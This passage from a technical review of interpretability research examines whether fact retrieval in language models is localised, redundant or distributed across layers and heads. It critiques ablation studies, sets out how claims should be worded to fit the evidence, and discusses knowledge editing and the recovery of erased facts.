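The depth of the alternative paths also depends on how the search works and which vectors are inserted at skipped layers. The search always takes the longest jump that works, so removing the upper limit favors deeper layers. In a control, Hochman and colleagues filled skipped layers with the vector from the preceding path layer instead of information about another subject. The average last layer of the alternative paths rose from 13.93 to 17.73 in LLaMA and from 18.06 to 20.87 in Qwen, while the average path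 length in LLaMA hardly changed, from 9.47 to 8.99. The researchers suggest that the conflicting information had forced the model to compute the answer earlier.

The primary paths ended at almost the same depth in both versions, but this is weak evidence of stability because the locking test had already set their upper limit.

The working hybrids suggest that some layers can substitute for others, even when the two paths don't match step by step. But about two-thirds of prompts had no working hybrid. The researchers also say they don't know whether the intact model uses the deeper layers to enrich the subject, or whether the alternatives are remnants of training. The greedy search may have missed other paths, so they treat their count as a lower bound on redundancy.

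A researcher could test whether an alternative path matters in practice by ablating the layers found only in the primary path together with those found only in the alternative.

### Contributions that add up at the last token

Chughtai and colleagues studied a later stage of recall, in which the model collects the answer at the last token. They describe this stage as additive, with contributions from subject heads, relation heads, mixed heads and MLPs. They define recall as additive when several components each directly raise the logit of the right answer relative to the average token, these components favour different sets of tokens, and their combined output favours the right answer more reliably than each does alone.

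To measure these contributions, the researchers split each head's output by the token it came from. An attention head adds up information from earlier positions, so its direct contribution to a logit is also a sum:

contribution = Σ Aⱼ (w · vⱼ) / S

Aⱼ is the last token's attention to position j, and vⱼ is what the head would write if it attended only to that position. The vector w is the direction that raises the right answer's logit, and S is the final scaling factor. A head counts as a subject head if its average contribution from the subject's tokens is more than ten times its contribution from the relation's tokens. It counts as a relation head if the reverse is true, and as a mixed head if it falls in between.

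Unlike the path search, this method finds contributions in the intact model. It also shows that some of them don't depend on the question. For example, a subject head still promotes "basketball" when the prompt asks which country Michael Jordan comes from. For questions about sport, the contributing heads are in well-separated layers. In Pythia-2.8b, a relation head in layer 13 promotes many sports, and a subject head in layer 22 promotes basketball in particular.

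The evidence that contributions are spread over layers is stronger for the correct answer's logit than for its margin over wrong answers, because relation heads raise the logits of right and wrong answers alike. When the researchers replaced the outputs of the leading relation heads with outputs from prompts about other subjects, average performance did not fall. They expected this because these heads barely respond to the subject.

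The measurements are also limited to direct effects. The researchers wrote the dataset by hand and accepted a prompt if the right answer was among the model's top ten tokens, although it usually ranked first. They saw similar mechanisms in other models, but preliminary results suggested that relation heads depend more on the subject in larger models.

### Different circuits for the same mechanism

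Two sets of components can each perform a task even when the model has only one mechanism for it. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* shows this for in-context copying in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt contained five random words, a target word, ten distractors, and then the first five words again. The model had to produce the target.

The researchers varied how common the words were in the training data and used an automated search to find a circuit for each condition. The search tests connections one at a time and discards those whose removal barely changes the output. With five models, five conditions and three repetitions, this produced 75 circuits.

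The circuits looked different. In the largest model, two circuits for words of similar frequency shared an average of 38.5% of their combined connections, and two for words of different frequency shared 36.6%. Most of the variation between circuits therefore came from repeating the search rather than from word frequency. When the model can do without any one of several connections, small differences in the data can determine which ones the search keeps.

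The circuits still performed the same computation, as far as the researchers could tell. Connections found for only one word frequency helped with the others almost as much, giving 81% to 97% of the benefit. In all but the smallest model, the connections common to most conditions recovered at least 99% of a circuit's performance.

The same tests could detect a real difference. The researchers trained small transformers to copy an answer from the prompt after one cue and give a memorised answer after another. In six models where direct ablations had confirmed that the two rules used different components, the tests found different circuits and different functions.

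The 75 circuits are better understood as overlapping descriptions of one mechanism with some spare connections than as 75 redundant routes. Disabling a circuit while leaving the rest of the model intact reduced accuracy to 0% in 69 cases and to at most 0.44% in the other six. If a second complete route had existed outside the disabled circuit, the model would have kept copying.

This is a reason for caution about the two paths to Merkel's mother tongue. Both come from a greedy search, so they could also be overlapping parts of a single mechanism.

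### Retrieval in particular heads

The best evidence for localisation concerns information in the prompt. Bick, Xing and Gu (2025), in *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, studied how models answer multiple-choice questions by letter. They describe a two-step mechanism in which a gather head condenses each option into the vector at its final token, and an aggregate head then combines these vectors to select an answer.

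Removing layers one by one from the end of Llama-3.1-8B steadily lowered its scores on six tests of factual knowledge and common sense, while its MMLU score stayed high until removing one more layer made it collapse. This offers another explanation for the sudden collapse that Gromov and colleagues saw, since cutting a block of layers might remove the heads that select the answer letter.

Bick and colleagues then took the first 18 layers, numbered 0 to 17, and removed all but one attention head in each of layers 16 and 17. They tested this reduced model with and without those two heads.

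| Heads left in layers 16 and 17 | MMLU | Knowledge and common sense |
|---|---|---|
| Head 22 in layer 16 and head 24 in layer 17 | 66.3% | 39.1% |
| Only head 24 in layer 17 | 24.4% | 39.2% |
| Only head 22 in layer 16 | 25.6% | 39.2% |
| Neither | 25.6% | 39.2% |

Removing either head reduces the MMLU score to chance, as expected if the two heads form a chain. The two heads, together with the layers below them, are also enough to reach 66%. This is evidence for both necessity and sufficiency, but only in a heavily pruned model that already lacked layers 18 to 31 and the other heads in layers 16 and 17, where backups might have been.

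The unchanged scores in the last column are less informative than they look. If they are plain averages of accuracy on the six tests, guessing would give about 33%. In that case, the pruned model was only about six points above chance before the final heads were removed, so its score had little room to fall.

In the full Llama-3.1-8B, copying seems to involve more heads, and different ones for different tokens. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, hid a short passage in a long document and asked the model to reproduce it. They counted a head as retrieving if it paid most attention to a token in the hidden passage and the model then produced that token. On average, 13 of the model's 1,024 heads (about 1%) met this test at each step, but 238 (nearly a quarter) did so at least once. Retrieval was therefore much more concentrated for any one token than over the whole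 answer.

The researchers identified the active heads at each step, masked them and ran the step again. Accuracy fell from 1.0 to 0 as the number of masked heads rose to 20. Other heads began to retrieve in their place, including some of the 20 that were most active on average, but they could not restore the lost accuracy. Masking the same number of generally active heads reduced accuracy less, as did masking random heads. The comparison favours the heads chosen at each step, because the researchers selected them for already attending to the right token.

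Song and colleagues also looked for important heads in LLaMA-1 7B, after finding that removing layer 8 or layer 10 reduced key-value retrieval. They removed the heads in those layers one at a time and concluded that a sparse set of heads was responsible. But removing any single head lowered accuracy by at most about 0.05, which is also compatible with several heads each making a small contribution.

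#### What counts as a retrieval head

The number of retrieval heads depends on how they are defined. *DySCO* (2026) says they typically make up less than 5% of all heads and that researchers use several criteria to find them. The original score measures how much of the answer a head copies word for word. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) points out that this score can miss heads that retrieve by meaning, for example when the model paraphrases a passage, so a small set of copying heads does not prove that all in-context retrieval is equally concentrated.

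Percentages of retrieval heads are also hard to compare between models. *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (2026) reports that models with fewer, wider heads had a similar number of retrieval heads, which made up a higher proportion of all their heads.

*Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids* (2026) tests sufficiency differently, by training hybrid models that keep only the attention heads responsible for in-context retrieval and replace the rest with recurrent components. These hybrids were about as accurate as earlier ones with many more attention heads. This does not show that the selected heads did all the retrieval in the original model, because a few recurrent heads still affected retrieval in the hybrids and the other components could have adapted during training.

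### Facts from the prompt and facts from the weights

*The Atlas of In-Context Learning* (Kahardipraja, Achtibat and colleagues, 2025) compared retrieval from the prompt with retrieval from the parameters in the same models. Some prompts included a passage with a false answer, such as that Mike Tyson was a firefighter, while others asked the question without a passage. The researchers estimated how much each attention head contributed to the answer in both settings. They labelled the 100 heads whose contributions increased most with a passage "in-context" and the 100 whose contributions increased most without one "parametric".

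Removing heads from the relevant group greatly reduced the share of correct answers in Llama 3.1, while removing random heads barely affected it. Removing parametric heads had little effect on questions with a passage, but removing in-context heads also hurt performance on questions without a passage. The researchers attribute this to in-context heads that interpret the question, a step the model needs wherever the answer comes from. The heads that interpret the question mattered most in the middle layers, and the heads that copied the answer mattered most in later ones.

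The study also tested the effect of deliberately activating the heads. Forcing the copying heads to attend to a poem's title made Llama reproduce it with a recall score of 93%, versus 16% for random heads. Inserting the outputs of parametric heads into a prompt about someone else transferred the original person's attribute with a score of 39%, versus 7% for random heads. The copying heads are therefore nearly enough to copy text once a researcher directs their attention to it, but the parametric heads carry only part of what the model needs to recall a stored fact. The study did not examine MLPs, which may supply some of the rest.

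These results support treating the two kinds of retrieval as partly separate. The researchers chose the number of heads in advance, so the results do not show that each kind uses about 100.

### Whether the two sides measure the same thing

The evidence for spread retrieval and the evidence for concentrated retrieval come mostly from different tasks, and from different points in the model.

| Study | Source of the answer | Where and when | Main finding |
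|---|---|---|---|
| Hochman and colleagues | Weights | Subject tokens, during enrichment | Several layers, mostly early |
| Chughtai and colleagues | Weights | Last token, during extraction | Several heads and MLPs that add up |
| Bick and colleagues | Prompt | Options and last token, while selecting a letter | One head in each of two layers, after pruning |
| Lin and colleagues | Prompt | Last token, while copying | About 13 heads at each step |

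Most of these findings are compatible. A model could build up a stored fact over several early layers and extract it through many heads, but rely on a few heads to copy a word from the prompt. Bick and colleagues propose a similar division, in which knowledge is spread over layers and heads but the retrieval of answer letters is concentrated in a few heads.

The unit of measurement also matters. Hochman and colleagues treat a whole layer as one step, so they cannot tell whether attention or an MLP carried out that step. Choe and colleagues found that the division between the two varies between model families. We also learn little about depth from counting heads. Thirteen active heads could all be in one layer or in thirteen different ones, so retrieval can be concentrated in a few heads and still be spread over layers.

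Two findings about the same kind of retrieval in Llama-3.1-8B appear to conflict. Bick and colleagues found that their pruned version of the model could not select the right letter without layer 16 or layer 17. But when Song and colleagues removed either layer from the full model, key-value retrieval stayed nearly perfect.

Later layers, which the pruned model lacked, may have compensated in the full model. But the studies also differed in their tasks and scoring, and Bick and colleagues used a version of the model trained to follow instructions. To separate these explanations, a researcher could run the same retrieval task on copies of one model that end at layers 31, 27, 23 and 19, and measure how much the margin falls when layer 17 is removed from each. If layers 18 to 31 compensate for the missing layer, the margin should fall more in shorter copies.

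## Wording the claim to fit the evidence

When a model still retrieves the answer without layers 12 to 19, a researcher can make at least five claims about the result. Each claim in this table needs more evidence than the one above it.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 1. We detected no effect | The measured change, with its confidence interval | Whether the experiment could have shown an effect |
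| 2. The band is unnecessary on these prompts | A check that the ablation removed something relevant, and a loss of margin inside an equivalence bound fixed in advance | Whether the intact model uses the band |
| 3. The band contributes, but later layers offset its loss | A freezing test in which the direct loss is much larger than the total loss | Whether those later layers retrieve the answer themselves |
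| 4. A second route exists | A joint ablation that costs more than the separate ablations combined, by more than matched controls do, and a demonstration that each route can produce the answer without the other | Whether each route is localised or spread out |
| 5. The mechanism is distributed | Several components that each contribute on the same prompt and are together enough to produce the answer, on many prompts | Whether the model has a spare route |

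The second and third claims can both be true of the same band, because a band can contribute to retrieval in the intact model and still be unnecessary if the model can retrieve without it. Words such as "unimportant" or "uninvolved" blur the two claims.

More evidence for the fourth claim does not establish the fifth, because a mechanism can be redundant or distributed without being both.

Even the first claim is easy to overstate. "Retrieval does not depend on the middle layers" could describe almost any null result. A more useful sentence would be "Setting the attention outputs of layers 12 to 19 to zero at the last token lowered the average margin by 0.02 on 400 prompts (90% interval −0.05 to 0.09)." From this, the reader can see that the MLPs were still running, that the researcher left the subject's tokens alone, and how large a loss is consistent with the data.

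### A worked case

In this invented case, a researcher studies stored-fact retrieval in a 32-layer model and measures the average margin over several hundred prompts.

| Run | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 4.0 | – |
| Layers 12 to 19 removed | 3.9 | 0.1 |
| Layers 12 to 19 removed, later layers held at their intact outputs | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Late heads removed | 3.8 | 0.2 |
| Layers 12 to 19 and late heads removed | 2.3 | 1.7 |
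| Layers 12 to 19 and a matched random set of heads removed | 3.7 | 0.3 |

The researcher first removes the band, and performance falls by 0.1. This result alone supports only the first claim. Suppose the researcher had also set an equivalence bound of 0.2, the 90% interval for the drop runs from 0.06 to 0.14, and the model fails a control task without the same layers. The second claim then holds for the average prompt, so the model can do without the band.

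The freezing test supports the third claim. With the later layers held fixed, ablating the band lowers the margin by 1.5, which is the band's direct contribution. The researcher's records show that a group of late heads adds 1.4 more to the margin when the band is missing. This accounts for the whole difference between the direct loss of 1.5 and the total loss of 0.1.

The joint ablation shows that when the band is gone, the late heads actively support the right answer and don't merely stop opposing it. Removing them lowers the margin by 0.2 when the band is present and by 1.7 − 0.1 = 1.6 when it is absent. If they had only stopped opposing the answer, removing them from the intact model would have raised the margin, and removing them after the band was ablated would have barely changed it.

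The interaction term is 1.7 − 0.1 − 0.2 = 1.4, which matches the extra contribution in the records. General damage does not explain the interaction. If ablating the random set by itself also has an effect of 0.2, as it should for a set matched for damage, its interaction with the band is 0.3 − 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.

The strongest claim that these results allow is therefore:

*On these prompts, layers 12 to 19 contribute about 1.5 to an average margin of 4.0. When they are missing, a group of late heads makes up about 1.4 of that loss.*

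This is the third claim with the backup identified. The results do not support the fourth claim, which requires a second route that can produce the answer. The late heads have only replaced the band's share of the margin, and they may be copying an answer that other layers retrieved. The results do not support the fifth claim either, because the researcher tested only one band and one group of heads and looked only at averages over prompts.

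#### The remaining 2.3

With both the band and the late heads ablated, the margin is still 2.3, which makes the right answer about ten times as probable as the wrong one. More than half of the original margin therefore comes from components the researcher has not examined, and calling the band and the late heads "the two retrieval routes" would leave those components out.

This remainder seems to have been there all along, since 1.5 from the band, about 0.2 from the late heads and 2.3 from everything else add up to 4.0 in the intact model. However, the 0.2 is a total effect, so it may also mask some compensation. Comparing every remaining layer's contribution in the intact run and the double ablation would show whether any of them changed.

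Those records would also show whether the 2.3 comes from one place or many, but not how much of it is retrieval, because the model might prefer "Seattle" to "Paris" after any prompt about an American-sounding landmark. To measure that preference, the researcher could repeat the double ablation with an invented name in place of the Space Needle. If a margin of 0.8 remained, only 1.5 of the 2.3 would depend on knowing the landmark.

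Changing one number in the table can change the claim. If removing the band and the random heads had caused a drop of 1.7, the drop from removing the band and the late heads together would not have shown anything specific about the late heads. If removing the band and the late heads had caused the full drop of 4.0, and restoring either one in a corrupted run had brought back the answer, the researcher could have claimed a second route.

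### Noise in one layer and in seven

*The Attribution Blind Spot* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how a null result can lead to a claim of distribution. The study tested whether a model's internal vectors reveal that it saw a passage during training. The researchers ran each model with and without the passage in the prompt, measured how the last token's vector changed at each layer, and trained a simple classifier on those changes. They scored the classifier by AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen training passage above a randomly chosen unseen one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

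The researchers then added random noise to the output of chosen layers at every token, scaling the noise to the normal spread of each layer's values. Noise of strength 0.1 lowered the AUC by 0.300 at layer 6 of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, but by only 0.001 at layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B. They proposed that Llama spreads the information over several layers, so that when noise disrupts one, the others make up for it. To test this, they added noise to seven layers at once.

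| Llama-3.1-8B layers with noise | Change in AUC at strength 0.1 | Change in AUC at strength 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 28 | −0.001 | – |
| 25 to 31 | −0.001 | −0.021 |
| 0 to 7 (control) | −0.387 | −0.405 |

Yu and colleagues describe the block's loss of 0.021 as about 20 times the single-layer effect and as direct support for distributed encoding. But they used noise of strength 0.5 in the block and 0.1 in the single layer. At equal strength, both lost 0.001, although the hypothesis predicts a larger loss from the block.

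The 0.021 drop in AUC is also not large relative to the variation in the measurements. The intact model's AUC had a standard deviation of 0.019 across the five parts of the data used for testing, and adding noise at layer 15, a control, raised the AUC by 0.013. Judged by either figure, the drop is not clearly distinguishable from zero, though a direct estimate of its uncertainty would be a better test.

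Matching the strength per layer would not make the comparison entirely fair, because noise accumulates in the residual stream. If the noise passed through the layers unchanged, seven independent additions of strength 0.5 would combine to about 0.5 × √7, or 1.3. A fairer control would add noise of that strength to one layer. The results for Mistral-7B come close to such a comparison, and spreading the noise over nine layers made little difference. Noise of strength 1.0 at layer 18 alone lowered the AUC by 0.039, and noise of strength 0.5 at each of layers 14 to 22 lowered it by 0.045.

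Llama's apparent immunity may have a simpler explanation. Its starting AUC in the noise tests, 0.957, matches the paper's figure for a classifier that reads all 32 layers. If the noise tests used that classifier, noise in layers 25 to 31 could not have changed anything it read from layers 0 to 24, while noise in the first eight layers would affect almost everything it read. The pattern in the table would then follow from where the noise enters, regardless of what the later layers encode.

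For Llama, these results support the first claim at strength 0.1 and suggest a small loss at strength 0.5. The large loss from the control in the first eight layers shows that the classifier's score could fall, but not that it was sensitive to changes in the last seven. The experiment also measured traces of training exposure rather than retrieval of an answer. Yu and colleagues say that their method does not establish whether a model drew on its memory or on the passage.

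### A "distributed" label that missed by one point

Setting thresholds in advance keeps researchers from choosing a definition of "distributed" that suits the result. But a threshold can hide much of what the experiment found, as it did in one of the tests in *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026).

The researchers taught language models small skills, such as changing the name or the total in a record. Each skill was a block of 20 learned vectors placed in the prompt. The skills worked well alone, but when a prompt contained two of them, the model often failed to carry out the second. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the second edit appeared in 99.5% of outputs when its skill was alone in the prompt and in 9.7% when another skill came first.

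Blocking all attention to the first skill's vectors, at every layer, brought the second edit back in 99.0% of outputs, a gain of 89.3 percentage points. The researchers then blocked attention in one third of the layers at a time. They had fixed two labels beforehand:

- **Localised:** one third of the layers recovers at least half of the full gain, and each of the others recovers less than a quarter.
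- **Distributed:** no third recovers half of the full gain.

| Layers where attention was blocked | Gain in percentage points | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|---|
| All | 89.3 | 100% |
| First third | 43.7 | 49% |
| Second third | 4.3 | 5% |
| Final third | 0.5 | 1% |

The model received the label "distributed" because the first third missed the 44.7-point threshold for half of the gain by one point. Yet the first third supplied 90% of the sum of the three separate gains. A reader who saw only the label would probably assume that the three thirds contributed about equally.

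The average also combined two different patterns. Each of the 18 test units was one second skill from one training run. Nine met the definition of "localised", all in the first third, and in eight others no third reached half. The paper gives no confidence intervals for these gains, so it is unclear whether the one-point shortfall would appear again in a new sample.

The label reflects a real gap between the three separate gains, which add up to 48.5 points, and the gain from blocking all the layers together, which is 40.8 points higher. When attention is blocked in one third of the layers, the other two thirds can still read the first skill, and that may be enough to disrupt the second. However, the gains measure how many edits succeed, not by what margin, so purely additive contributions could produce the same gap.

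*When Skills Fail to Compose* says that the labels describe the response to the intervention, and that applying them to the failure in the unmodified model would require more evidence. One reason is that blocking every layer has the same effect as leaving an empty gap in place of the first skill, so the full gain does not isolate a pathway by which the first skill interferes. The paper also says that an unsuccessful search for a local cause rules out only the interventions tested and does not establish a distributed mechanism. The same is true of a null result from ablating layers 12 to 19.

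We would report the gains themselves by saying that blocking the first third of the layers recovered about half of the lost edits, while blocking either of the other thirds recovered few. This wording doesn't depend on a threshold, and it would hardly change if the gain from blocking the first third had been two points larger.

### Where a fact is and where to edit it

The wording of a claim about retrieval affects what people do with it. A developer who reads that the middle layers store a fact may try to correct or delete the fact there.

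*Does Localization Inform Editing?* tested whether causal tracing, the method that pointed Meng and colleagues to the middle MLPs, identifies the best layer to edit. The researchers ran causal tracing on the MLPs of GPT-J for 652 facts that the model completes correctly. They then used ROME, the editing method Meng and colleagues based on their tracing results, to change the weights of one MLP layer and make the model give a specified false answer. If tracing shows where to edit, the edit should work better at layers with larger tracing effects.

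Tracing results barely helped predict whether an edit would succeed. At layer 6, the usual choice for ROME in GPT-J, the correlation between the tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

A ceiling effect may partly explain the mismatch. ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to predict. But the researchers also tried four other goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it, with four editing methods, and tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variation. The result was nearly the same for facts that tracing had located in only a few layers, so a wide spread of storage does not explain the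 mismatch.

The paper concludes that tracing and editing measure different things. Tracing shows where the model's internal vectors carry information about a fact during a run, while editing tests where a change to the weights can alter the answer. A successful edit therefore doesn't confirm where a fact is stored. If ROME can change a fact at almost any layer, its success at layer 6 is weak evidence that the fact was stored there.

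#### Why one layer can override many

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* suggests that many layers could store a given fact, that some happen to do so, and that an edit to a different layer can override what they contribute. This might explain how changing one layer can replace an answer that several layers help retrieve.

Hochman and colleagues propose instead that an edit works by changing a stage that the subject's vector must pass through, whether or not the fact is stored there. This would explain why an edit can succeed at layers other than those that tracing identifies. It fits less well with ROME's high scores at almost every depth of GPT-J, since most of the paths that Hochman and colleagues traced ended in the early to middle layers. The two studies used different models, so a fair test would require tracing the paths and making the edits in the same model. If the proposal is right,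 edits should work better at layers on a fact's path than at layers the path skips.

In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) tested more directly what edits do. They edited facts in GPT-2 XL, LLaMA-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B with ROME and with MEMIT, a related method that spreads each change over several layers. They then looked for a single set of weights in an edited layer that would undo many different edits when set to zero. They found one for each combination of model and method, covering between 4.5% and 15.3% of the layer's weights.

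On facts not used in the search for these weights, removing the weights made the original answer more probable than the edited one in 68 to 82% of cases. The model's top answer matched the unedited model's in 60 to 78%. Zeroing weights cannot add a fact about a subject that the search never included, so in most of these cases the model probably still held the original fact. However, the test facts came from the same ten relations as the facts used in the search, so some recoveries may reflect a restored preference for common answers.

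Holmov and colleagues also found that in GPT-2 XL, a ROME edit made the edited layer contribute about 35 times as much to the new answer as it usually contributed to the original one. Later attention layers amplified this signal, while later MLPs behaved much as before. When the researchers kept the critical weights at zero during editing, ROME's success rate fell from 98% to 38%. They conclude that these edits suppress the original fact without erasing it.

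An edit can therefore change the answer without disabling the routes that led to the old one, if it produces a stronger signal than they do. So a successful edit at one layer is not evidence against distributed retrieval.

Edited facts may be spread over fewer layers than the facts they replace. *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) found that edited facts survive further training less well than facts learned in the original training, and that freezing the edited layer during further training helps preserve them. The paper's hypothesis is that an edit is concentrated in the layer it changed, while an original fact is spread over several. Another explanation it gives is that the model was trained on many phrasings of the original fact but only a few of the edited one. A researcher could distinguish between these explanations by editing one layer with many phrasings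 of the new fact.

#### Removing a fact

Removing a fact is harder than overriding it, because removal requires disabling every route that can produce the answer. In the worked case, a developer who knew only that the band had a direct effect of 1.5 might delete its contribution and find the margin still at 3.9. Deleting the late heads' contribution too would lower the margin to 2.3, which still puts the right answer well ahead. A developer who took the first null result as proof that the band played no part might remove everything else and leave the band's contribution of 1.5 in place.

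A fact that seems erased can also come back later. In *Forgetting Is Not a Fix* (2026), researchers erased a fact about the Eiffel Tower from small models and then erased unrelated facts. They measured the negative log-probability of the answer in nats, which is close to zero when the model is confident in that answer. In Qwen2-0.5B, it was 0.05 before the fact was erased and 8.91 afterward, then fell to 5.21 and 4.85 as they erased two other facts. If the answer is a single token, its probability rose from about 1 in 7,400 to 1 in 130.

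The recovery is far below the original level, and the result concerns one fact in very small models. A third model could barely recall the fact before the edits, so it adds little evidence. The partial recovery shows that a successful check after one edit may not hold after the next, and the paper recommends repeating the check after every later edit. It doesn't show that the model had a second route, since the later changes may have weakened whatever was suppressing the first.
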